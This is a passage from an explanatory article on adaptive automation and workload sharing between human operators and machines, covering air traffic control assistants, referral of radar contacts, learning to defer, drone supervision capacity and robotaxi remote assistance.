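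The controller has 15 seconds to accept or reject a proposal, and if the controller doesn't answer, the program carries it out. This arrangement is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The program stops making new proposals after 30 seconds, so it uses a timer instead of a second threshold.

### What happened at lower thresholds

IJtsma and colleagues tested the system on 18 students and staff who knew air traffic control from coursework and earlier experiments, and excluded two who performed much worse than the rest. Each participant worked through the same traffic scenario with each of the three thresholds and without help. The scenario had about 11 aircraft at a time and nine built-in conflicts, and participants could only change headings. The researchers rotated the map between runs so that participants would not recognise the scenario.

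With a threshold of one decision, the program's help was active 24% of the time. Participants created about eight additional conflicts on average, fewer than with a threshold of three or no help, and they also made fewer heading changes. When the program controlled the traffic alone, it created three additional conflicts.

The count of additional conflicts slightly favours the system, because the count uses the same critical pairs as the trigger. Short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft will soon be too close, are a more independent measure. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017), reports a median of zero alerts per run at the lowest threshold and two in each of the other conditions.

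The lowest threshold therefore gave the safest traffic, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. At lower thresholds, participants reported slightly lower mental demand but more effort and frustration. Their total number of inputs also stayed about the same, because they had to accept or reject proposals. The only case in which two aircraft came too close occurred at the lowest threshold, after a participant rejected the program's advice.

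Participants accepted about 85% of the proposals, but many complained that the program interfered with their plans. They often deliberately put an aircraft on a conflicting heading to solve an urgent problem, intending to turn it again a minute or two later. The program treated every turn as final, so it counted the first turn of a sensible plan as a bad decision. A higher threshold makes these interruptions less frequent, but the program still can't distinguish planned temporary conflicts from mistakes.

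Professional controllers probably plan further ahead than students, so IJtsma and colleagues expect them to find the system more frustrating. The researchers conclude that it may be more realistic to let controllers choose the level of support. If the system does adapt, they would prefer it to help combine information and leave decisions to the controller. That kind of help could also cause problems, as it did for the students with the table of aircraft information.

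### CODA: an assistant for routine tasks

CODA (controller adaptive digital assistant) is a prototype for controllers who handle aircraft between airports, funded by SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. It takes no part in handling conflicts, so it does not need to predict how a controller plans to resolve them. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

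CODA has three modes, which differ mainly in what happens if the controller does nothing.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | CODA takes the task after a short time for a veto |

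The designers considered more modes but thought controllers would lose track of them. With only two modes, the designers could not have distinguished automation that needs the controller's permission to act from automation that acts unless the controller tells it to stop.

Keeping aircraft apart, detecting and resolving conflicts, and dealing with emergencies are always human tasks. CODA may not take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. It can help with work such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, preparing a standard arrival route, passing on routine information or preparing a handoff, but the task must have limited consequences, and the controller must be able to see it and take it back.

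Whether CODA may help with a task depends on the task's purpose. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic can be eligible, but the same change is the controller's job if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. When CODA takes over a task, the prototype moves it to CODA's side of the screen and manages it there, but has no authority to issue separation instructions or to talk freely with pilots.

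### Three triggers and a worked example

CODA's triggers are traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Traffic covers the number of aircraft and how complicated their paths are. Task load covers routine jobs that are waiting or about to arrive. Estimates of mental state, based on physiological and behavioural signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, indicate how much support the controller needs.

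The system rates each trigger as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), once for the present and once for the near future. It then takes a weighted average of the two ratings:

*S* = *w*₁ × present rating + *w*₂ × predicted rating, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

The highest of the three scores determines the mode. Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights or thresholds, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose both weights are 0.5, Proactive-Light starts at a score of 2.5 and ends at 1.5, and Proactive-Strong starts at 3 and ends at 2.

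For example, traffic may be medium now while several aircraft are about to enter the sector, so the prediction is high and the score is 2.5. If the other two scores are lower, CODA switches from Manual to Proactive-Light. When those aircraft arrive and more are on the way, the score reaches 3 and CODA switches to Proactive-Strong. It stays in that mode when the score falls to 2.5, then returns to Proactive-Light at 2 and to Manual at 1.5. Each score must last for a minimum time before the mode changes.

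CODA may enter Proactive-Strong, its most assertive mode, only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This requirement is meant as a precaution, but the estimate is probably the least dependable of CODA's measurements. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about how some mental states affect bodily signals.

Two of the rules also seem to need more work. If the estimate of mental state becomes unreliable, CODA drops from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, or from Proactive-Light to Manual, even if traffic is still heavy, so a loose sensor could reduce the help a busy controller gets. And because the highest score determines the mode, signs of fatigue could start Proactive-Light when traffic is light, although the paper describes mental state as a reason for more help only when traffic or task load is also high.

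Six ratings at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, too many for a controller to learn or a safety analyst to check one by one. The team therefore also trained a small decision tree, which reduces them to a few short rules such as "increase automation if traffic is high or soon will be". To see whether people agreed with such rules, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers about what CODA should do in particular combinations.

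### What controllers demanded

The team held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years in the job, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The most specific demands came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended.

The controllers objected most clearly to the prototype's five-second limit for a veto, which they called much too short. They said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and they wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started it. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because they plan about that far ahead.

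They wanted less information about their own mental state than the system could provide. They thought a simple fatigue alert would be enough, with details on request. They suggested that the system could also alert a supervisor. On the radar screen, they wanted a symbol next to anything CODA had changed. They asked for training and for only moderate use of the assistant, so they would keep their skills.

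Controllers also said that they would not use an assistant that needed constant checking. This condition is hard to meet because most of the extra time saved by Proactive-Strong, compared with Proactive-Light, comes from not checking. For example, if a routine task takes ten seconds, and reading and approving CODA's proposal takes four, Proactive-Light saves six seconds. Proactive-Strong saves all ten if the controller ignores the announcement, but only about six if the controller reads it and considers a veto.

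The workshops show what a few experts would accept, but Veyrié and colleagues state that they did not measure any effect on workload, awareness or safety. They expect CODA to cut routine work and leave controllers more attention for traffic. Bonelli and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary results from tests with people in a separate paper, but the 2026 paper does not use them to claim a benefit and lists controlled tests as future work. The closest measured support comes from the eight retired controllers, who missed fewer conflicts in heavier traffic when automation handled their routine tasks, though in that study the automation stayed on for the whole run.

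### Who may trigger a shift?

Inagaki argues that a machine should sometimes take authority without asking the human, because there may be no time. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a critical speed, the pilot can still stop on the runway, and above it the pilot must continue. If the engine fails just below that speed, a pilot who hesitates for a second or two may brake too late. Inagaki's mathematical model of this decision implies that the pilot should decide if the failure comes early enough, and the computer should decide if it comes very close to the critical speed. If the pilot must always decide, the display should at least give a direct instruction to go or abort.

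He also describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, flies the aircraft clear and then gives control back. It does not require the pilot's consent, because the pilot may be unconscious.

One reason to require the controller's consent is that the software may lack information about the controller's plans. The Delft program could not detect that a controller planned to turn an aircraft again in a minute. Similarly, a controller may be deliberately delaying a CODA task that looks routine, perhaps so that the order of arrivals can still be changed. The controller is also responsible for the result, so automation that reassigns tasks by itself can create the mismatch between responsibility and authority that Johnson counted on the flight deck.

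But asking for consent gives controllers another decision to make when they are busiest, and it relies on them knowing when they need help. The monitoring controllers in the 1999 study did not notice that their awareness had declined, so they might not have asked for help.

In Inagaki's examples, the decision takes seconds, there is usually one right action, and the pilot is unlikely to have a better plan that the machine lacks. A controller resolving a conflict, by contrast, usually has minutes and several reasonable options. Inagaki's argument therefore supports machine authority in the last seconds before a collision, when the BFU also wanted pilots to follow TCAS rather than the controller. It gives much less support to a program that imposes a heading because the controller's last few decisions looked poor.

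CODA is a compromise in which the machine can start shifting tasks and the controller can stop it. This seems reasonable for routine tasks, because a mistaken shift does little harm and the controller can usually reverse it. But it works only if the controller has time to notice the announcement, and a controller handling a dozen aircraft may miss a five-second message.

### Predefined and real-time allocation in European guidance

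The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a related distinction in its 2024 guidance on AI. Its Level 2 covers AI systems that work with a person under human oversight. At Level 2A, called cooperation, the person and the system follow a division of tasks that the designers set in advance. At Level 2B, called collaboration, they can change their strategy and the division of tasks in real time. Veyrié and colleagues explain that Level 2B also requires them to communicate and maintain a shared picture of the situation.

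A program that always prepares handoffs while the controller does everything else would fit Level 2A. CODA is closer to Level 2B because it reassigns tasks as conditions change, but Veyrié and colleagues describe it as an early exploration rather than a mature Level 2B system.

Simpler adaptive systems are harder to classify. A program that takes over handoffs at 16 aircraft and returns them at 13 changes the division of tasks in real time, but it follows a rule its designers set in advance. It also has no shared picture of the situation and cannot discuss a change of strategy, which suggests it belongs nearer to Level 2A.

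Such a program would still need more testing than a fixed division of tasks. For a fixed division, it may be enough to show that the controller can do the assigned work in light and heavy traffic. Tests of CODA's three modes also have to cover each move up or down between them, including a return to Manual while the controller is still busy.

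## A radar screen experiment: choosing which cases to pass to a busy operator

CODA and most of the other adaptive systems for air traffic control move whole kinds of task, such as handoffs, between the controller and the machine. A machine can also split one kind of task, deciding some cases itself and referring the others to a person. Each case it refers leaves the person less time for the rest.

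In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out which cases a machine should refer to a human operator whose accuracy falls as task load rises. They then tested their solution on people using a simulated radar screen. The screen shows moving objects, called contacts, each either hostile or harmless. The machine estimates the probability that each contact in a batch is hostile, classifies some itself, and refers the rest to the operator, who examines them from scratch and makes the final decision.

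### The referral index

The machine decides whether to refer a contact by comparing the average penalty for its own mistakes with the average penalty for the operator's. In the experiment, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm (labelling a harmless contact hostile) and 12 for a miss (labelling a hostile contact harmless). Correct decisions and referrals carry no penalty.

Let *p* be the machine's belief that a contact is hostile. If the machine labels the contact hostile, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 8(1 − *p*). If it labels the contact harmless, the expected cost is 12*p*. It chooses the cheaper label:

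machine's expected cost = the smaller of 8(1 − *p*) and 12*p*

Both expected losses are 4.8 at *p* = 0.4. The machine's decisions have their highest expected loss at this belief, which is below 0.5 because a miss causes a larger loss than a false alarm.

The operator's expected cost depends on the task load *w*, the number of contacts the machine refers in the batch. Let *T*(*w*) and *F*(*w*) be the operator's true and false positive rates at that load. The contact is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and the operator then raises a false alarm at the rate *F*(*w*). It is hostile with probability *p*, and the operator then misses it at the rate 1 − *T*(*w*). So

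person's expected cost = 8(1 − *p*)*F*(*w*) + 12*p*(1 − *T*(*w*))

Kaza and colleagues define the *referral index* as the difference:

*R*(*p*, *w*) = machine's expected cost − person's expected cost

The index is the amount the team can expect to save by referring the contact to the operator. If making a referral has its own cost, the designer adds it to the expected cost of having the operator decide.

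The operators classified contacts with a decision tree, a series of questions about features such as speed and altitude. An operator who follows it without mistakes has a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. For a contact with a belief of 0.4, the average penalty is 8 × 0.6 × 0.046 = 0.22 for false alarms and 12 × 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.62 for misses, or 0.84 in total. The index is therefore 4.8 − 0.84 = 3.96. The table repeats the calculation for a contact that is probably harmless, and for an operator whose rates have worsened under load to an illustrative 75% and 20%.

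| Machine's belief | Machine's cost | Person's cost at 87% and 4.6% | Index | Person's cost at 75% and 20% | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 | 2.16 | 2.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.67 | −1.07 |

Even the overloaded operator is much better than the machine on the contact at 0.40. The contact at 0.05 now stays with the machine, because it is almost certainly harmless and the overloaded operator would raise a false alarm one time in five.

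### How many contacts to refer

Suppose the machine must refer exactly *w* contacts. The team's total expected cost is what the machine would incur by classifying the whole batch itself, minus the sum of the indices of the contacts it refers. The first term is the same whichever contacts it refers, so the best choice is the *w* contacts with the highest indices. This ranking works because, in the model, the operator's accuracy depends only on how many contacts the machine refers, so swapping one contact for another doesn't change the other indices.

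Each contact referred to the operator makes the operator busier, which changes the indices of the other contacts. The machine therefore can't just refer every contact with a positive index. For each permitted load *w*, it recalculates the indices and adds up the *w* highest, then keeps the load with the largest total. With 30 contacts and loads from 6 to 15, this takes ten rankings. Checking every possible group of those sizes would mean comparing about 614 million groups.

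A batch of four contacts shows how the search works. The operator's rates at each load are invented.

| Load | Operator's true and false positive rates | Index at belief 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.2 | At 0.05 | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87%, 4.6% | 3.96 | 2.12 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 84%, 8% | 3.65 | 1.79 | 1.50 | −0.10 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 78%, 16% | 2.98 | 1.10 | 0.85 | −0.75 | 4.93 |
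| 4 | 75%, 20% | 2.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 | −1.07 | 2.85 |

The machine should refer only the contacts at 0.4 and 0.6. Also referring the contact at 0.2 would save 0.85 on that contact, but the extra work would lose 1.36 on the other two.

The designer only needs to measure the operator's two rates at each load, which doesn't require understanding how the operator thinks. By contrast, the controller in Firouznia, Peng and Hui (2018), *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks*, divides jobs using a model of how the brain weighs evidence and how stress changes the way people decide. Such a model could in principle predict behaviour in untested conditions, but it has many more parameters to get right.

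### Measuring the operator

Kaza and colleagues used their first experiment to measure the two rates. They recruited 28 adults with a median age of 26 through public advertisements. Participants clicked on a contact to see its speed, altitude, origin, weapons and other details, worked through the decision tree, and pressed a button to classify the contact as hostile or non-hostile. In early trials, people took 9 to 15 seconds per contact, which is 8 to 13 contacts in two minutes, so the researchers considered loads of 6 to 15 contacts.

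After three practice rounds, each participant completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts, and could rest between rounds. If time ran out, the system labelled the remaining contacts at random, with about a 50% chance of either label. The researchers averaged the results at each of the four loads and drew straight lines between the averages to estimate the rates at other loads.

A very simple model came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. It assumes that people take 12 seconds per contact and follow the tree correctly, so they finish ten contacts and leave the rest to chance. With 15 contacts, two thirds get the tree's accuracy and one third get a coin toss:

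true positive rate = ⅔ × 87% + ⅓ × 50% ≈ 75%

false positive rate = ⅔ × 4.6% + ⅓ × 50% ≈ 20%

These rates match the illustrative ones for the overloaded operator. In this model, all of the decline comes from the coin tosses, and the operator's judgement doesn't get worse under pressure.

The penalty for overload is therefore partly the researchers' choice, and they say they labelled unfinished contacts this way for convenience. A real system would more likely use the machine's label. The machine in the second experiment had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18%. If it labelled the five unfinished contacts at those rates, the team's rates at a load of 15 would be about 85% and 9%. The true figures would probably be somewhat worse, since the machine refers the contacts that are hardest for it to label. But overload would still do much less harm than in the experiment,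 and the best load might be higher.

The researchers also excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the contacts, which left 18 of the 28 participants. Anyone who took more than about 21 seconds per contact would have fallen below that limit. Some of the ten may not have been trying, but others may have been careful and slow. The measured rates therefore describe people who kept up reasonably well, and a machine that used those rates would send a slower operator too much work.

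### The optimal policy against random referral

The second experiment had 15 new participants, and the researchers kept 14 of them. It compared the optimal policy with a *blind* policy that ignores the individual contacts. The blind policy uses the average accuracy of the machine and the operator to calculate the best fixed number of referrals, in this case seven, and then picks that many contacts at random.

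The researchers prepared 12 batches of 30 contacts and applied both policies to each batch, so every participant completed 24 rounds, in random order. The machine used a simpler decision tree than the operator's. Participants received 84 contacts over the 12 rounds under the blind policy, and between 70 and 100 under the optimal policy, which rarely passed them more than nine in a round.

The team's mistakes were less costly under the optimal policy. Kaza and colleagues compared each participant's average cost under the two policies with a paired *t*-test, which gave *t* = 25.61. If the policies were equal, a result this extreme would occur by chance less than once in 500 billion experiments.

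A *t* of 25.61 with 14 people means the average saving was almost seven times the standard deviation of the savings. The advantage was therefore very consistent from person to person, though *t* doesn't measure its size. Some of this consistency came from the experiment's design. Under the blind policy the machine classified 23 of the 30 contacts in every round, and the penalty for its mistakes on these did not depend on the participant.

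Kaza and colleagues also report a "worst-case" comparison, with *t* = 4.99. They say they added one standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracted one from the optimal policy's. Because lower costs are better, this increases the optimal policy's advantage. A worst case for the optimal policy would do the reverse, so either the description contains an error or the test was easier than a real worst case.

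The blind policy was also easy to beat because it chose contacts at random. Almost any policy that referred the contacts the machine was unsure about would probably have done better. If half of the contacts are hostile, the average loss on a randomly chosen contact is 1.86 when the machine decides and 0.96 when a careful operator does, so referring it reduces the loss by only 0.90. Referring a contact with a belief of 0.4 reduces the loss by up to 3.96.

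A fairer comparison is with a constant-load policy, which ranks the contacts by index but always refers the same number. Kaza and colleagues made this comparison in simulation, using 25 sets of conditions and 2,000 batches of 20 contacts for each. The optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's under every set of conditions, but almost the same as the constant-load policy's. They did not test the constant-load policy on people because calculating the best constant load for a real task would take a large amount of data.

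The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing contacts by index, but weak evidence for varying how many are referred in each batch. The optimal policy seldom referred more contacts than people could finish in two minutes, so participants were rarely overloaded. A constant load may be better in practice, because changes in load can cause stress and fatigue. The optimal policy should have a larger advantage when batches differ more, for example if most are quiet and a few contain many ambiguous contacts.

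### Contacts that are hard for both

The ranking also depends on the assumption that the machine and the operator make their errors independently, so that once we know whether a contact is hostile, the machine's difficulty with it does not help predict the operator's. This assumption is often wrong, because a hostile aircraft that flies like an airliner may mislead both.

Suppose contacts at a belief of 0.4 are so ambiguous that operators have a hit rate of only 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The operators' expected loss is then 3.36, and referring such a contact reduces the expected loss by 1.44 instead of 3.96. Referring a contact at 0.2 that the operator can classify with the usual accuracy would reduce it by 1.79. The machine would still rank the contact at 0.4 first, even though referring the one at 0.2 would help more.

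The machine's tree merged several branches of the operator's tree, so some contacts were probably hard for both the machine and the operator. This overlap doesn't undermine the result against the blind policy, because the researchers measured the actual losses from the decisions. But the operator could look at details that the machine's tree ignored, which made referral unusually useful. The index could be much less reliable if the person and the machine had only the same ambiguous picture.

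### What the operator makes of a referral

Kaza and colleagues assume that the operator never sees the machine's assessment and does not treat the referral itself as a clue. They justify this by the short time available for each decision. In longer use, operators might notice that the machine tends to send them doubtful contacts and change how they classify those contacts.

There is some evidence for hiding the model's prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people averaged 60.2 when they did not see it and 57.8 when they did. But hiding the prediction may not be enough if people know that the model has declined to give one.

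Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged the first three patients without AI. In later cases, some clinicians saw an AI's prediction for each disease. For others, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers hid some correct predictions because a real system would not identify wrong ones perfectly.

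| Decisions where the AI was mostly wrong | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians gave about as many unneeded treatments as they did without AI, but they missed significantly more of the needed ones. Some may have taken the deferral message as a hint that the patient did not have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference properly.

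If radar operators reacted the same way, rates measured without referrals would make referral look better than it is. With the clinicians' rates and the radar costs, a case at a belief of 0.4 has an index of 1.39 if the person decides as they would without AI, and 0.82 if they decide as the clinicians did after the message. The clinicians could see the AI's predictions for the patient's other diseases, which may have drawn their attention away from the disease the AI left to them. Radar contacts are separate, so the effect could be smaller there. To find out, designers should measure the operator's rates while the machine is referring cases.

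### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study the same kind of division under the name *learning to defer*. It grew out of *rejection learning*, which dates back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In rejection learning, a model declines to answer when it is unsure and incurs a fixed penalty for each refusal. *Predict Responsibly*, by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), replaced the fixed penalty with one based on the errors of the person who decides instead. Suppose a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but a model that has learned to defer would keep them if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

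The referral index makes the same comparison and adds the effect of load. It models the operator more crudely in one respect, because it uses one accuracy figure for all hostile contacts and one for all harmless contacts. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that good automation depends on estimating both human and machine error for each case. That would solve the problem of contacts that are hard for both, but it requires far more data on human decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the usual training methods need every expert's answer to every training example, and proposes asking only some of the experts about each one.

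Early methods also set no limit on how many cases each person could receive. If one expert was better than the model and all the other experts, the best policy was to send that expert everything. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) gave each person a maximum number of cases and weighted false alarms and misses differently. Their system estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimize the expected weighted total of errors. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that total by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

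Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved a result close to the ranking by referral index. If a person must handle a fixed share of the cases, that person should get the ones where their expected accuracy exceeds the machine's by the most. If the machine is better on every case, the person should get the ones where its lead is smallest. In their tests, which included recorded human labels for blurred and noisy images, assigning cases this way led to fewer errors than assigning them at random, at every share they tried. But nobody worked under the policy, and they assumed that people are just as accurate with a large share as with a small one.

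### Fatigue and queues

Participants in the radar experiment could rest after every two-minute round, so the results are weak evidence about performance at the end of a long shift. Kaza and colleagues leave fatigue and trust in the automation to future work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue. Its system counts the cases a person has handled in a session and assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls. Each referral therefore makes the person less accurate later, an effect the radar index leaves out. The system may keep a moderately hard case now so that the person is fresher for a harder one.

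On a set of images in 100 categories, their system averaged 74.0% accuracy across different splits of the work, compared with 71.0% for the best of four earlier methods. When the simulated person tired quickly and all the methods had trained for this, the figures were 72.4% and 67.4%. These tests used simulated people whose fatigue followed the same kind of curve the system had trained on, which favours it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which only the fatigue curve came from real people. The curve was based on radiologists whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and the system again did best.

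When a system receives cases continuously, the cases it refers may also have to wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, included these delays in learning to defer for social media posts awaiting human review. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can answer questions or send them to an expert with a queue. They proved that the system should refer questions less readily as the queue grows.

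In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the expert has a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. These values imply that in the last round, the system should refer an answer if its chance of being right is below about 69% when the queue is empty, or about 44% when three questions are already waiting. The thresholds are lower in earlier rounds, because each referral also delays questions that have yet to arrive.

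The system also has to learn how reliable the language model is, but it can check an answer only by referring the question. If a few early results overstate the model's reliability, the system may stop referring that kind of question and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use the lowest reliability estimate that the evidence reasonably allows, so it refers more questions while it is still learning. Versions that used the observed average did worse.

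In this model, the expert always gives the right answer, however long the queue is. In the radar model, the operator makes more mistakes under load, but no work carries over from one round to the next. A real operator with a growing queue may both keep cases waiting and start to rush. The argument for referring fewer cases would then be stronger than in either model, but only if the machine decides well enough on the cases it keeps.

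## Drones and robotaxis: how many vehicles one person can supervise

The machine in the radar experiment could refer fewer contacts to the operator when the operator was likely to be overloaded. But a drone with a fault or a robotaxi facing a closed road may need help immediately, however busy the operator is. In such cases, designers control the operator's workload mainly by choosing how many vehicles to assign to each person.

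### Neglect time and interaction time

A simple estimate of that number needs only two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator takes to get it performing well again. Suppose a drone can search for 180 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 30 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the operator can attend to 180 ÷ 30 = 6 others, then return to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise seven drones:

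vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Researchers call this number the *fan-out*. The idea comes from Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) review their measures for robots in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*. Another of those measures is *attention demand*, the share of time a vehicle needs the operator. Here each drone needs the operator for 30 seconds out of every 210, or one seventh of the time, so the fan-out is again seven.

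The estimate depends on what the designer considers acceptable. If a stricter standard for the search cut the neglect time to 90 seconds, the estimate would fall from seven drones to four. Seven is also an upper limit, because the operator would have no free time and each drone would have to need help exactly when the operator finished with the previous one.

### Adding waiting time

Real drones often have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish several reasons for this. The operator may need time to work out what a drone has been doing, the drone may have to queue behind others, or the operator may not notice that it needs help. Mary Cummings is the engineer who later proposed allocating functions by type of reasoning. With waiting time included, the formula becomes

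vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds for the operator's attention before a 30-second interaction, one person can supervise 180 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 5 drones, compared with seven if there were no wait.

The formula fits some delays better than others. If the operator spends the 15 seconds working out what the drone has been doing, each visit takes 45 seconds, and only four other visits fit into the neglect time. But if the drone spends those seconds waiting in a queue, the operator is busy with another drone, and the formula counts some of the operator's time twice. The result is then better treated as a cautious estimate, which may be reasonable if a waiting drone is wasting fuel or drifting off course.

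In a simulation of several independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times lowered the estimated number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%. That would reduce seven drones to about two. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator had to step in only for exceptions, this kind of delay lowered the estimate by 36%. Better alerts might therefore help more than controls that are a few seconds faster to use.

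### Where performance fell

Cummings also tested larger numbers of vehicles in an experiment she published with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007. In it, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to drop once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

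Queues help explain why it drops so far short of 100%. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large number of vehicles and take 30 seconds on average, some more and some less. Standard queueing theory then gives these average waits:

| Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds |

The 70% limit probably applies more widely than the missile count does, because a missile that flies itself to a target needs little attention. In the earlier example, the operator would be busy all the time with seven drones, 71% of the time with five and 57% with four. The limit therefore suggests four or five drones, close to the estimate that includes waiting time.

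### An assistant for the drone operator

Software can also help the operator decide what to do next. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested a program that suggests up to three actions at a time to a person supervising six drones in a simulated search and rescue mission. They cite an earlier study in which even experienced operators had difficulty with three drones when the control tasks were extensive.

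The drones scan their areas and use image recognition to look for people. When a drone detects a person with high confidence, it stops and waits for the operator to confirm. When its confidence is lower, it scans further and sends an alert that expires. The operator also handles malfunctions and can change the drones' altitude, speed and confidence thresholds.

To train the program, Barr and colleagues recorded people doing the task without it, then generated about 1,000 slightly altered versions of those missions. The program learned from them to predict how an action would affect the rest of the mission. A second group then flew four 20-minute missions each, two with the program's advice and two without, and half of the group had the advice first.

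| Result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | – | 20% more |
| Area searched | – | 26.2% more |
| Changes to search settings per mission | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 58.94 | 57.52 |
| Drones that participants thought they could manage | 6.83 | 7.54 |

The workload scores did not differ significantly, although a study this small could miss a modest increase in work caused by the advice. The evidence for the extra targets is fairly weak. Its *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result for the area searched is much stronger (*p* = 0.002).

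Most of the additional changes to settings came directly from the program's advice, and they may explain much of the improvement. If the operator raises the confidence threshold, a drone stops less often for the operator to check a rock or a tree limb, so its neglect time increases. Barr and colleagues simulated raising, lowering and keeping the thresholds for eight of the earlier participants. Raising them found the most targets for five participants, and keeping them unchanged was best for the other three.

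Participants' belief that they could manage more drones is not evidence that they could, because nobody in the experiment supervised more than six.

### What a robotaxi's remote assistant can do

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has far more vehicles per person than any of these experiments. Nobody watches a particular car. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the driving software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and an available *remote assistant* certified for that type of request answers it. The assistant then waits for a request from another car. The exchange usually takes seconds.

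Assistants' tasks range from checking whether the car is clean or empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion or delay acting on it, for instance until a cyclist has passed. Assistants cannot steer or brake, but Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, they had used it only in training.

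Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla's remote assistants can take control and drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its trucks do not depend on an answer from a remote assistant and will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if none comes.

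Waymo's software drives the car, and an assistant cannot operate the controls but can sometimes decide when the car moves. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that a car asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant handles the request. This is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer acts once a person approves, although Waymo's software can also refuse.

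The software can reject bad advice, but it does not always do so. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Both the assistant's mistake and the software's failure to catch it contributed to the violation.

### About 43 vehicles for each assistant

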